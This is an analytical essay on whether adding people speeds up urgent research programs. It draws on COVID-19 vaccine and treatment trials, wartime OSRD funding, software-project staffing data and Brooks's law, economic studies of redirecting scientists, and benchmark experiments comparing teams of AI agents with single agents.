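In December 2020, Sanofi and GSK announced that older adults had responded poorly to their vaccine because the doses contained too little of the viral protein, reportedly after a faulty measurement. They had to reformulate the vaccine and repeat an earlier stage of testing, which delayed it by many months. One more person checking that measurement might have helped more than several hundred additional trial staff.

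A shortage of specialists does not explain every failure either. The German company CureVac had worked on mRNA since 2000, ten years before Moderna was founded. Its vaccine was only about 48 percent effective, and the company withdrew its application for approval in October 2021. CureVac used natural mRNA, while its two successful rivals used a chemically modified kind that provokes less inflammation and so allows larger doses. Many researchers think this choice was the main reason for the disappointing result, though new variants also played some part. Adding people to CureVac's trial would have revealed the weakness sooner but would not have fixed it.

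These cases suggest that once a company had chosen a design, the number of talented people working on it had little influence on whether it succeeded. They are only weak evidence that small teams are better, because Moderna was the most successful small company and Merck was one of the less successful large ones. More than 120 COVID-19 vaccines were in development within five months of the first reports of the disease, and most of their developers, large and small, never brought one to market.

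Moderna also relied on many people outside the company. Government scientists helped choose the vaccine's design and ran its first trial, an international foundation paid for the first batch, and contractors made most of the product. BioNTech similarly relied on Pfizer, and the Oxford scientists on AstraZeneca. In all three cases, a small group with the right earlier research worked with a much bigger organization that could run trials and factories.

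### Treatment trials that competed for patients

Warp Speed chose a few vaccines and supported each heavily. In the search for treatments, thousands of doctors and scientists started trials largely on their own initiative.

*The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 689 trials that researchers had planned or started by April 9, 2020. The median trial aimed to enroll 120 participants. Of the 689 trials, 110 studied only hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that some early reports had made famous. By August, more than 254 trials were testing the drug, according to a survey cited in *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* (Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues, 2024).

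Small trials like these can rarely settle whether a drug works. Suppose a quarter of hospital patients die and a new drug would reduce this to a fifth, which would save many lives in a pandemic. A trial needs about 2,900 patients to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 120 patients, the chance is about 10 percent. Twenty-four trials of 120 patients use about as many people as one trial large enough to answer the question.

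Researchers could later pool the 24 results only if the trials had measured similar outcomes and had proper comparison groups. *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019* found that in June 2020 only 479 of 674 registered trials had a valid control group.

Janet Woodcock, a senior US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official who led Warp Speed's work on treatments, had her agency count the useful trials. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Should Force Soul Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System* quotes her as expecting about 6 percent of all trial arms (groups of patients who get the same treatment) to yield data that doctors could act on. According to her figure in Applied Clinical Trials' *Where Are the Therapeutics to Combat COVID-19*, 5 percent of more than 400 trials were both randomized and large enough. The reports differ on whether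 she counted arms or whole trials, but either way about 19 in 20 were unlikely to settle their question.

*How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials* gives a more favorable estimate than the previous count, though it used a different sample and different standards. Of the 500 early trials it examined, 29.9 percent met all three of its criteria for being informative.

The extra trials also slowed down the good ones. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022), a summary of a workshop requested by the FDA, reports that, with some exceptions, small trials had used up patients and clinical capacity by the time larger, well-designed ones were starting. If so, the marginal return to another group of researchers was sometimes negative. A λ between 0 and 1 can't represent this, because in that formula an extra researcher always adds something.

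Woodcock, however, described competition for patients at major medical centers while people elsewhere were dying without access to any trial. An extra research team might therefore have done harm at a major center, but it might have helped by enrolling patients at a community hospital in another team's trial.

The crowding arose partly because doctors wanted to help and existing drugs were quick to try. Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told the same workshop that existing drugs can bring small gains quickly but rarely a breakthrough, according to his slides in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2021). Ordinary incentives also contributed, since researchers racing for an early answer may choose such projects even when a slower one would be worth more.

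### One British trial

The United Kingdom organized much of its hospital research around a single trial, RECOVERY. Researchers at the University of Oxford ran the trial, which randomly assigned patients to one of several treatments or to usual care. According to *COVID-19 clinical trials*, they wrote the protocol in two days. By June 2020 they had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. Glasziou and colleagues estimate that this early result saved between half a million and two million lives.

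RECOVERY was a platform trial, which means it tested several drugs under one set of rules and could add new drugs or drop useless ones without setting up a new trial. The drugs could also share a comparison group, which reduces the number of patients needed. If each group needs n patients, testing nine drugs takes 18n patients in separate trials but 10n in one platform trial.

The American counterpart was ACTIV, a set of platform trials that NIH organized. Stern and Trusheim compare how quickly the two programs enrolled patients.

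| Treatment | RECOVERY | ACTIV |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 7,351 patients in 140 days | 164 patients in 273 days |
| Plasma from recovered patients | 5,795 patients in 232 days | 1,163 patients in three separate studies, which took 230 to 438 days |

The aspirin comparison exaggerates the difference, because ACTIV gave aspirin to people who were not in the hospital and stopped early when the complications it measured proved unexpectedly rare. The plasma comparison is fairer. The United States had far more patients than Britain, and two of its three studies started about a month earlier, but the three together enrolled a fifth as many people.

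A shortage of researchers does not seem to have been the reason. Stern and Trusheim credit Britain's National Health Service, whose shared electronic records let RECOVERY find patients at many hospitals and follow them with little extra work. The American studies relied on narrower networks, and each site found patients in its own way. Shared records complemented the work of trial staff, and the United States could not have quickly made up for lacking them by hiring more staff.

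Even a good protocol needed such support. BioCentury's *Mastering master protocols* examined 16 trials of this general type and found that only RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care, had lived up to their promise. The World Health Organization's platform trial, for instance, lost time getting approval in many countries.

American researchers did better when they merged their efforts. One of the ACTIV trials joined with REMAP-CAP and a third platform to test high doses of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Together they treated 1,181 patients with it in 276 days, while a conventional trial of a similar question treated 130 in 371 days. Stern and Trusheim present this as a success for the platforms' statistical methods, but the merger probably mattered more, because no statistical method could increase recruitment ninefold.

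One expert said in an interview that four platform trials had produced about 90 percent of the evidence for recommended treatments, though nobody has measured the share precisely. Glasziou and colleagues report that researchers recorded more than 8,000 randomized COVID-19 trials, of which about 17 percent had reported results by early 2022. They also report that six large platform trials recruited about 135,000 patients and tested roughly 50 treatments with a little over $100 million in funding.

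### Concentrated and distributed funding

Gross and Sampat compare how the United States spent its research money in World War II and the COVID-19 pandemic. OSRD gave more than a third of its funding to MIT and Caltech, and more than 90 percent went to ten states. Senator Harley Kilgore objected at the time that relying on a few elite institutions would shut out useful ideas and so delay results. Gross and Sampat describe the decision to concentrate or spread funding as a choice between a better average result and a better chance of an unusual one.

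They think concentrated funding makes more sense when outsiders are less capable, when the work is hard to divide, or when good results are hard to tell from bad ones. OSRD put radar work in one place because the parts had to fit together, but it spread out the malaria drug work because chemists could test the drugs separately.

Operation Warp Speed concentrated its vaccine money on eight candidates. Their contracts totaled roughly $20 billion, about three-quarters of the program's $26.5 billion in contracts, though much of this was for buying doses. NIH, by contrast, spread $3.9 billion over 2,126 COVID-19 grants. It got money out faster than its usual reviews allowed by favoring one-year additions to existing grants, but this left the choice of problems largely to the scientists who applied.

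By Gross and Sampat's criteria, treatment trials needed central direction more than they appeared to, even though hospitals all over the country could have run them. Finding out whether a drug works requires thousands of patients, so a hospital with fifty can contribute only by joining a larger trial. Small trials also make good results hard to recognize.

OSRD's medical branch had provided such direction. It divided scarce penicillin and the patients to test it on among investigators, and shared out malaria compounds so that chemists did not duplicate one another's work. Gross and Sampat found no equivalent body in 2020. They suggest that the size of modern science may have made such a body harder to run, since federal research spending is now about fifty times OSRD's peak budget. Gross and Sampat add in *Crisis Innovation* (2022) that dozens of other pandemic problems might have benefited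 from coordinated research.

The wartime comparison has limits. OSRD had one customer, the military, which could say what it needed and order its units to use the result. In the pandemic, hospitals, schools and families all needed different things. OSRD's central planners also made mistakes, such as spending heavily on synthetic penicillin.

### Was the vaccine an easy case?

The vaccines may show very little about crash programs in general because the circumstances were so favorable. Most people recover from COVID-19 without treatment, which suggested that a vaccine could prepare the immune system to fight it. Infections were common enough for trials to finish quickly, volunteers were plentiful, governments promised to buy the product, and the design was nearly ready. By contrast, researchers have been looking for an HIV vaccine since the 1980s and still do not have one.

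The objection is right about the total time, because eleven months is a poor forecast for a vaccine against a disease that the body cannot clear by itself, however many people work on it. It does less to weaken the evidence about where extra staff helped. Almost any medical discovery must still be tested, manufactured and distributed, and people can speed up parts of each step.

Pfizer's antiviral pill Paxlovid targeted the same virus as the vaccines, but its design was less ready at the start. Chemists began with a compound that Pfizer had made against the related SARS virus in the early 2000s, and they needed roughly four months to turn it into a drug that people could swallow. US authorization came in December 2021, about 21 months after they began. Design took about a fifth of that time, compared with less than a hundredth for Moderna's vaccine. A few more good chemists might have saved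 weeks on Paxlovid, which they could not have done at Moderna, but most of the 21 months went to other steps.

The favorable circumstances matter more for the strategy of backing several candidates. For a harder disease, each of six independent vaccines might have only a 0.05 chance of working, and the chance that at least one works would then be about 0.26. A government that built factories for all six in advance would most likely end up with six useless factories. It might do better to spend the money on more early research and wait to build until it had a promising design.

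## Statistical studies of staffing, schedules and redirected scientists

Software companies have recorded the staff, duration and cost of thousands of fairly similar projects, which allows comparisons that three one-off crash programs do not. Nearly all the cost of a software project is labor, and programmers seldom have to wait for scarce materials, so the effect of adding staff is easier to isolate. Economists have used other data to study where additional scientists come from and how well they do after changing fields.

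### The shortest possible schedule

Lawrence Putnam and Barry Boehm, two early researchers on software costs, found that a project's duration rises with roughly the cube root of the work in it. QSM's *The Impossible Region, Revisited* gives the relationship as

duration in months = c × (effort in person-months)^(1/3)

One formula for a software project's normal schedule, in months, is c times the cube root of its effort in person-months. Putnam put c at 2.15 in 1978, and Boehm put it at 2.5 in 1981. Data from Quantitative Software Management (QSM), which sells software estimation tools and keeps a large database of completed projects, give 2.0 for projects completed this century. At these values, a job of 64 person-months would normally take between eight and ten months. A job needing eight times the effort would take twice as long, with a team four times as large.

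The formula describes how managers usually staff jobs of different sizes, but not what happens when they double the staff on the same job. According to *Using the PNR Curve to Convert Effort to Schedule* (2023), Boehm also studied that question, examining more than 750 projects that had tried to beat their optimal schedule (the best compromise between cost and speed). None finished in less than 75 percent of the optimal time.

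Steve McConnell compared several published studies and cost models in his book *Software Estimation* (2006). In every curve he plotted, more spending shortens the schedule, but never by more than 25 percent. Bertrand Meyer, writing in Communications of the ACM (2019), thinks this result deserves the name "Shortest Possible Schedule theorem". The curves differ on how much each time saving costs and on whether a slower schedule with fewer people saves any money.

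*Tradeoffs Between Schedule and Effort*, a section of McConnell's book, gives Putnam's estimates of the effort required. The last column below applies them to a job that would normally take 6.4 people ten months.

| Schedule | Total effort | Average team |
|---|---|---|
| 15% shorter | +100% | 15.1 |
| 10% shorter | +50% | 10.7 |
| 5% shorter | +25% | 8.4 |
| Normal | No change | 6.4 |
| 10% longer | −30% | 4.1 |
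| 20% longer | −50% | 2.7 |
| 30% longer | −65% | 1.7 |

Every row implies a parallelization penalty, λ, of about 0.2. Doubling the team shortens the schedule by about 13 percent, and reaching the 25 percent limit would take a team more than four times the normal size. Real projects would not all give nearly the same λ, so the table must come from Putnam's model rather than directly from records. Some critics thought the model exaggerated how much extra labor a shorter schedule requires, but McConnell reports that an international collection of project data from 2005 gave very similar results.

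Meyer describes the 25 percent limit on schedule compression as something like a universal constant of software engineering, which is too strong. QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* explains that a schedule is "impossible" only in the sense that none of the 4,000 projects in its database at the time had reported achieving it. The limit also depends on the normal schedule, which is an estimate, and a company can beat a padded estimate by 30 percent without doing anything remarkable. Boehm's later cost model does not let planners enter more than 25 percent compression, so the models may agree partly because they share a convention.

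Projects that hurried are also hard to identify. Gaffney (2008) warns that a database may not record which projects finished faster than their normal pace. In *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2005) compared the actual compression of 161 industry projects with the ratings in Boehm's model and concluded that people are generally optimistic about how much they are compressing a schedule. If so, some projects that managers describe as heavily compressed ran at close to the normal pace, and their costs are weak evidence about the effects of hurrying.

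The 25 percent limit is even harder to apply to a first atomic bomb, because it is measured against a normal schedule, and nobody knows what that would have been. Los Alamos took about 27 months from opening to its first test, and a quarter of that is nearly seven months. But Los Alamos was already a crash program, so it had presumably used up part of whatever saving was possible.

### Large teams in QSM's database

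A 2005 QSM study of 564 information systems compared projects with fewer than five people to those with more than twenty. For a system of 100,000 lines of code, the small teams took an average of 9.12 months and the large teams took 8.92, about a week less.

That week cost about $1.84 million, at $12,000 a person-month. According to QSM's summary of the research, a team that peaked at 32 people used 178 person-months, while one that peaked at four used 24.5. The large teams also created more than five times as many defects, and QSM thinks that fixing these used up the time the extra people had saved. This rework would slow a project even if its members lost no time in meetings.

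Kate Armel's *Technology Can Only Do So Much* describes a later QSM analysis of the most heavily staffed projects, building on research by her colleague Donald Beckett. In projects of up to 100,000 lines of code, very large teams finished in average time or less. Above about that size, the advantage disappeared. Heavy staffing at best kept the schedule within the normal range, though the large teams still did not take notably longer than average.

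The penalty for heavy staffing was instead higher cost and lower quality. A heavily staffed project of 50,000 lines cost $5.6 million, compared with $2.0 million for an average one, and at a million lines the costs were $87.9 million and $11.7 million. The big teams' software also had more defects for its size, and this gap grew with the size of the project.

A crash program might pay eight times the usual price to get the same product a few months sooner, but it could not accept many extra defects in a bomb or a vaccine. If large teams also produce more defects outside software, the defect figures are therefore a stronger argument against using them in such programs than the costs are.

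According to McConnell's book, Putnam divided about 500 business projects, averaging 57,000 lines of code, into five groups by team size. Schedules shortened as teams grew from about two people to between five and seven, but teams of nine to eleven took longer. Teams of fifteen to twenty took about as long as teams of nine to eleven and used far more effort. Armel found that large teams did well on projects of this size, but she compared them with the average project, and that average includes very small teams that were slow. The two results could both be right if teams of twenty are slower than teams of five but faster than teams of two.

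The best team size also varies with the project. *Finding the Optimal Team Size for Your Project* (Armel, 2012) describes Beckett's analysis of 1,920 projects in four size groups. Among the smallest projects, teams of two to four had the best schedules, and larger teams did much worse on both time and cost. The team size with the lowest cost rose steadily with project size, but the pattern for speed was less clear.

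In *Staff That Project!* (2013), Beckett grouped more than 2,000 projects by size and divided each group into quarters by number of staff. He found no sign that larger teams had shortened schedules. Among the biggest projects, those with the most staff took longest.

### Bad teams or troubled projects?

Beckett's article also describes a project he once joined that was supposed to peak at 25 people and last about eight months. He was the sixtieth person on the team, which grew to 80, and the project took 18 months. In a database this would appear as a large team with a long schedule, but at least some of those people probably joined because the project was already in difficulty.

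If managers add people only to hard projects, comparing small teams with large ones could badly understate the benefit of adding people. Suppose four people finish an easy project in eight months and a hard one in fourteen, and that sixteen more people would cut the hard one to nine. Small teams would then finish in eight months and large ones in nine, so the additions would look useless even though they saved five months on each hard project.

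*Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell 1999) cites a British study of "runaway" projects, which had exceeded their planned schedule or budget by more than 30 percent. About half of their managers had tried to regain control by adding staff. A *Communications of the ACM* column on QSM's 2014 almanac suggests that this habit may also explain why similar systems have such different numbers of staff. Comparing projects with the same number of lines of code does not rule this out, because programs of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty.

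Beckett (2014), in *Engineering Systems*, compared the 13 best and 10 worst of 276 engineering software projects. The best were at least one standard deviation better than average on both time and effort, and the worst were at least one standard deviation worse on both. The worst had four times as many staff and took three times as long. Beckett concludes that managers should use the smallest team that can do the work.

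Part of that result follows from Beckett's definition of the best projects, which he chose partly because they used few person-months. Such projects usually have small teams. The customers also differed, with the US military accounting for 28 percent of all the projects but 80 percent of the worst ones. Military projects had about 2.2 times as many staff as others of the same size, and Beckett suggests that they may also have faced stricter controls, which would slow them down at any size. He found no evidence that the bad military projects were more complex.

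Another of his findings is relevant to crash programs, which often overlap stages of work to save time. On average, 43 percent of design and coding overlapped in the worst projects, compared with 16 percent in the best. Beckett thinks the worst teams started coding before they knew what to build, and then had to redo the code. That is plausible, but managers who are already late also have more reason to start coding early.

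Other gaps in the data probably make large teams look better than they are. QSM's database contains only completed projects, so it leaves out any that collapsed after a burst of hiring. It also overrepresents companies that measure their work carefully. QSM has a commercial interest in the subject, since its customers pay for help in setting realistic schedules and would need less of it if hiring could rescue unrealistic ones. Managers' habit of adding staff to troubled projects is a bigger problem than any of these, because it could reverse the sign of the result. Still, the data make it unlikely that large teams routinely halve schedules, since that habit would have to hide an enormous benefit in one sample after another.

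### What critics of Brooks's law dispute

Meyer calls Brooks's law a description of bad management. He argues that a manager who keeps adding people to meet a deadline will create communication problems, but a competent manager can use a larger team to improve a project and would be foolish not to.

Meyer concedes that Brooks was writing only about projects that are already late, and objects more strongly to people who apply Brooks's law to staffing at any stage. Brooks also made a broader but more modest point, that estimators confuse effort with progress and so assume that people and months are interchangeable. Meyer agrees, and gives the example that if a project needs three developers for a year, hiring 36 won't finish it in a month.

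On Putnam's figures, the fastest possible version of Meyer's project would take about thirteen people nine months. This estimate is consistent with Brooks's law because it assumes that all thirteen start at the beginning. If the manager instead hires ten newcomers in the tenth month, the shortest-possible-schedule result no longer applies, but Brooks's law might.

McConnell's 1999 article argues that Brooks's law holds only in the final phases of a project. Meyer also cites this article as a definitive refutation of Brooks, but its argument limits the law rather than refuting it, and its title ends with a question mark. Twenty years after first publishing the law, Brooks still called it "the best zeroth order approximation to the truth."

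QSM's data cannot settle the argument over Brooks's law, because they show how many people worked on a project but not when each person joined or what was forecast just before. Armel concludes that it's hard to tell whether adding staff to a late project makes it later. Project Times' reprint of her analysis, *Adding Manpower to a Late Software Project Makes it Later*, adds a line saying that "later" is the correct answer but keeps her original conclusion a few sentences below.

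### Weapons and industrial products

Research on the cost of faster development began with military hardware. In *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), Peck and Scherer studied twelve American weapons programs. On average, development cost 3.2 times the original estimate but took only 1.36 times as long as planned. The military may have spent heavily to stay on schedule, which would fit Scherer's later theoretical work on the cost of faster development. But contractors competing for work also had good reason to quote a low price, and that alone could explain much of the difference. The averages therefore can't be used to calculate the cost of finishing a month sooner.

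For *Research and Innovation in the Modern Corporation* (1971), Edwin Mansfield and colleagues asked managers of industrial innovations what the same project would have cost on a faster or slower schedule. Because each project is compared with itself, the tendency of difficult projects to attract more staff does not bias the comparison. But the answers are opinions about schedules that nobody tried, and Yang and colleagues' work suggests that managers are too optimistic about compressing schedules. These studies are closer to a crash program than software studies are, since they include prototypes, materials and factories. They mostly measure spending, though, which can speed up a project through overtime, spare parts or a second prototype as well as through more engineers.

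### More money for the same scientists

Romer (2001) points out in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* that if researchers are the only input, spending on research equals their number multiplied by their average pay. When the number is fixed, a bigger budget can only raise their pay. A company can then hire more scientists only by taking them from another company.

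Romer calculates that raising US research spending by 1 percent of national output would have required about 500,000 more research workers, if each cost $200,000 a year to hire and equip. Training new researchers takes years. A doctorate took four to eight years after a first degree, and Los Alamos finished its work in just over two, so students who started a doctorate the day it opened would have graduated too late.

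Foreign scientists responded faster than American students did. Between 1986 and 1995, annual US doctorates in natural science and engineering rose from about 12,500 to 19,000. Doctorates awarded to noncitizens doubled from 4,500 to 9,000, while those awarded to citizens rose from 8,000 to 10,000. A government can add scientists and engineers even faster by admitting people who are already trained.

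In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) measured how much research money went into higher pay by comparing scientific workers' wages in a large government survey with changes in federal research spending over time. Because he used direct federal spending, he did not have to guess whether companies were relabeling old work to collect a subsidy.

Romer reports an example from Goolsbee in which federal research spending rose by 11 percent as a share of national output between 1980 and 1984, during a defense buildup. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. If spending on physicists rose in line with the total, the additional money bought only about 4.5 percent more of their time. Goolsbee concludes that the usual estimates of how well research funding works may be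 30 to 50 percent too high. Higher pay also raises costs for companies that receive no federal money, so they do less research.

The study measures wages, not discoveries, and its findings are somewhat uncertain because other things besides federal spending changed in the early 1980s. If private electronics firms were also hiring physicists, Goolsbee may have attributed some of their effect on pay to the government. Average pay can also rise when the mix of workers changes. But some of the higher pay may have led experienced people to work longer hours or put off leaving research, in which case it produced more research work.

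A wartime program can avoid part of the problem by controlling pay, as Los Alamos did with its salary scale and its enlisted men. But this doesn't increase the number of physicists, so the shortage leads instead to priority lists, such as OSRD's, and disputes over who may recruit whom.

Romer considers the defense that targeted funding moves scientists to better projects even if it cannot increase their number. He doubts that governments can choose projects better than the market can, and notes that even supporters of such programs hesitate to claim this. The claim is much easier to defend in a war or a pandemic, when almost everyone agrees on the most urgent problem. The benefit then depends on how readily scientists switch to that problem and how good they are at working on it.

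### The price of changing direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied the first of these using grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The agency usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for a particular topic and invites applications. Myers used grant data from 2002 to 2009, according to a summary of the paper by the American Council on Science and Health. He measured how close each scientist's work was to a topic by comparing the words in the abstracts of their earlier papers with those in the invitation.

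Scientists mostly applied for funding to work on topics they were already studying. The American Economic Association, which published Myers's paper, charts the probability of applying against the similarity of the topic and the money on offer. It notes that scientists were much more responsive when the topic was close to their existing work. Myers concludes that getting scientists to change direction even slightly requires substantial funding.

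His estimates of the amount are hard to compare. In an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that moving one scientist by one standard deviation, a small difference in practice, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies usual funding of about $330,000 a year. ACSH's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* gives a much lower figure, an award about 65 percent larger than the scientist might have received for staying put. The first figure may be the cost of attracting someone whose research is farther from the funded topic, and the second may be the premium in a typical award. The abstract of the published version gives no number.

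Myers found that the higher productivity of the scientists who pursue targeted grants may more than offset the additional cost of targeted research. ACSH reports that the grants increased publications by 16 to 24 percent, with no improvement in quality, and that many scientists returned to their main interests when the money ran out. Their return would not be a problem for a crash program, which needs people only until it finishes.

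The topics in Myers's study were not a random sample. Congress often presses the agency to fund research on particular diseases, and it may favor those where scientists already see good opportunities. If so, the scientists Myers studied cost less to redirect than they would have for a randomly chosen topic, though urgent problems aren't random topics either.

The price would probably be much lower in an emergency, when people also respond to patriotism, fear, the wish to help and the chance of doing important work, as the rush to start COVID-19 treatment trials suggests. The amount a scientist demands to apply for an ordinary grant in 2005 is therefore a poor guide to how many would volunteer in 1943 or 2020. It may be a better guide to how much volunteers must learn, because part of the money compensates scientists for new equipment and lost expertise.

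### The pivot penalty

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, studied what happens after scientists change research direction, using millions of papers and patents. They measured the size of each change by comparing the journals a paper cites with those its authors had cited before. For patents, they compared technology classes. The paper score runs from zero, for a scientist who cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, to one, for a scientist who cites none of them.

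Impact fell steeply as papers moved farther from their authors' earlier work. Among the closest papers, 7.4 percent were in the top 5 percent of their field by citations, compared with 2.2 percent of the farthest. Inventors showed a similar decline, and the penalty has grown over the past five decades. The penalty held across fields and career stages, and for scientists working in teams as well as alone.

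Scientists whose work is going badly may be more likely to try something new, which would make moving look harmful even if it were not. Hill and colleagues dealt with this partly by looking at events that scientists had not chosen, such as the retraction of a paper they had built on. A retraction gives scientists a sudden reason to leave the area, whatever their own talents. Those who moved farther after one still had less impact.

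The pandemic led many scientists to move unusually far from their earlier work to study COVID-19. Papers on the disease received a great deal of attention on average, but they had less impact the farther their authors had moved from what they knew. The subject's popularity could offset some of this penalty, so a scientist might reasonably move into COVID-19 research for the citations, even though a virologist would have written a better paper.

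Citations are an imperfect measure of usefulness in an emergency. Scientists may overlook good work by someone unknown in the field, so part of the penalty may reflect reputation rather than quality. A paper that rules out a worthless treatment can save many lives and receive few citations. A fall from 7.4 to 2.2 percent also doesn't mean that a redirected scientist does a third as much useful work, because most work in a large program doesn't have to rank among the best in its field.

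Fry, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Consolidation in a Crisis*, found that papers from the first months of COVID-19 research had smaller teams and involved fewer countries than earlier coronavirus research. Researchers in a hurry may have avoided the work of coordinating a large group. But the first papers to appear are also those that small groups can finish quickly, such as descriptions of a few patients, rather than 30,000-person vaccine trials. The finding is therefore better evidence of how researchers start work in an emergency than of which team size produces a vaccine fastest.

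The pivot penalty probably affected the wartime laboratories, where many physicists had to learn about microwaves or the motion of fluids. But a directed program can reduce the penalty in ways that academics who change subject on their own usually cannot. It can choose people from neighboring fields, give a musician a technical job instead of a research problem, and bring in someone like Geoffrey Taylor to explain the physics to everyone else.

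## Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can give a task to one AI agent and then to ten copies of it. The copies have the same training and start at the same time, and nobody adds them because the project is already in trouble, so these experiments avoid the biggest problem with the software statistics.

Experiments comparing teams of AI agents with single agents measure different things, depending on what stays fixed as the number of agents grows. In a fixed-budget experiment, the whole team shares the computing that a single agent would have used. This tests whether dividing the work is worthwhile, but it adds no labor. In a split-information experiment, each agent sees only part of the data, and researchers compare the team with a single agent that sees all of it. The difference shows how much performance is lost because the agents have to communicate. In an added-agent experiment,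 every new agent brings its own computing budget, as a newly hired physicist brings a full working week.

Only experiments that add agents test the marginal return to labor directly. The largest reported losses for teams come from experiments that split a budget or information among the agents.

### Dividing one budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team got the same total number of steps as a single agent, so each member had fewer. In the four kinds of team they tested, members worked separately, reported to a coordinator, talked to one another, or both reported to a coordinator and talked to one another.

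| Tasks | Single agent's score | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

The team columns give the change relative to the single agent's score. Across all six benchmarks the average change was almost exactly zero.

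The financial tasks are easy to divide. One agent can read a company's regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third studies the company's operations, and a coordinator combines their findings. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences of steps. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the blocks and crafts the wall. When a coordinator divided that job among three agents, one researched the recipe, one checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and only the third did useful work.

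This is serial dependence on a very small scale, but the losses were this large because of the experimental design. If every member had had a full budget, one could have made the wall alone while the others did nothing, and the team would have scored about as well as a single agent. The 70 percent loss also came from teams whose members could not talk to one another and whose answers nobody compared. That loss is good evidence against splitting a small budget on a sequential task, but weak evidence that extra labor slows such a task down.

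Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could already solve about 45 percent of the tasks. Part of this is arithmetic, since a perfect score is only 59 percent higher than a score of 63 percent, but that does not explain why some teams did worse than the single agent. The researchers' statistical model predicted the best arrangement in 87 percent of cases not used to fit it, but explained only about 37 percent of the variation in scores. They used only 20 tasks each for the software and command-line benchmarks, so differences of a few percent there mean little.

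### Splitting the information

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,620 experiments in which data was divided among 2 to 100 agents, who had to compute a result that depended on all of it. The experiments covered 30 kinds of task and used three models that anyone can download. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, each agent can send one result to a collector. In others, such as computing running totals, each agent mainly needs its neighbors' results. The hardest tasks, such as sorting a long list, may require every agent to hear from every other. The table shows the percentage by which teams' success rate fell below a single agent's when they used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

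| Agents | Collecting results | Working with neighbors | Rearranging all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 49% |
| 10 | 33% | 70% | 85% |
| 50 | 46% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 62% | 100% |

The amount of data grew with the team, so the single agent's job got harder too. With a hundred agents' worth of data, the single agent solved 20 percent of the easiest tasks, compared with 10 percent for the team. The loss on neighbor tasks shrank between 50 and 100 agents because the single agent got worse, while the team's success rate barely changed.

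The scoring was also strict, because it counted the share of agents that gave the complete correct answer, whereas a laboratory needs the answer only once. In one run, a hundred agents calculated a checksum, a number that summarizes a set of data. Eighty-six agreed on one value, and the other fourteen gave eleven different values. A human team would probably have appointed one person to report the result.

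The agents often chose one agent to collect everyone's data without being told to. This worked well for finding the largest number, but it made the results worse in the hardest tasks because one agent had to process all the data. Los Alamos had a similar problem when the same few leaders sat on most of its committees.

Liu and colleagues also examined why runs failed. In 37 percent of the runs they reviewed, agents answered before they had enough information, and one did so after hearing from only 28 of the 100 other agents. In 29 percent, agents received all the data but calculated wrongly. Better models would probably make both mistakes less often. But in a sorting task, every agent would still have to receive a lot of data.

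### Adding agents with their own budgets

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put 10 agents in a simulated company for 20 rounds, then repeated the experiment with 20 agents. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Agents could ask for and share information without penalty, and all were instructed to maximize the company's total revenue.

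| Model | Tasks completed by 10 agents | Tasks completed by 20 agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 293 | 1.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 204 | 1.54 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 187 | 1.82 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 82 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75 | 121 | 1.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 108 | 1.74 |
| o3 | 34 | 73 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 27 | 2.29 |
| Perfect cooperation | 204 | 400 | 1.96 |

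The median ratio for the eight models is about 1.8, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.83. That is higher than any of the economists' estimates, but the comparison favors the agents because each added agent came with two tasks of its own, much as new staff at the Rad Lab could start work on a new radar. The experiment therefore measures how much more a bigger team gets done in a fixed time, not how much sooner it would finish one job.

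Yadav and colleagues see a serious coordination problem in the same runs because o3-mini's "pipeline efficiency" fell from 95.4 percent with ten agents to 46.8 percent with twenty. Most of that fall seems to come from a change in the measure. The ten-agent figure is the share of tasks that agents submitted once they had all the necessary information. For all eight models, the twenty-agent figure is the number of completed tasks divided by 400, roughly the most that perfectly cooperating agents could complete. Calculated the second way, o3-mini's ten-agent efficiency was 51.4 percent, which the researchers also report in their results on longer and shorter runs. By this measure, doubling the team reduced o3-mini's efficiency by about a tenth.

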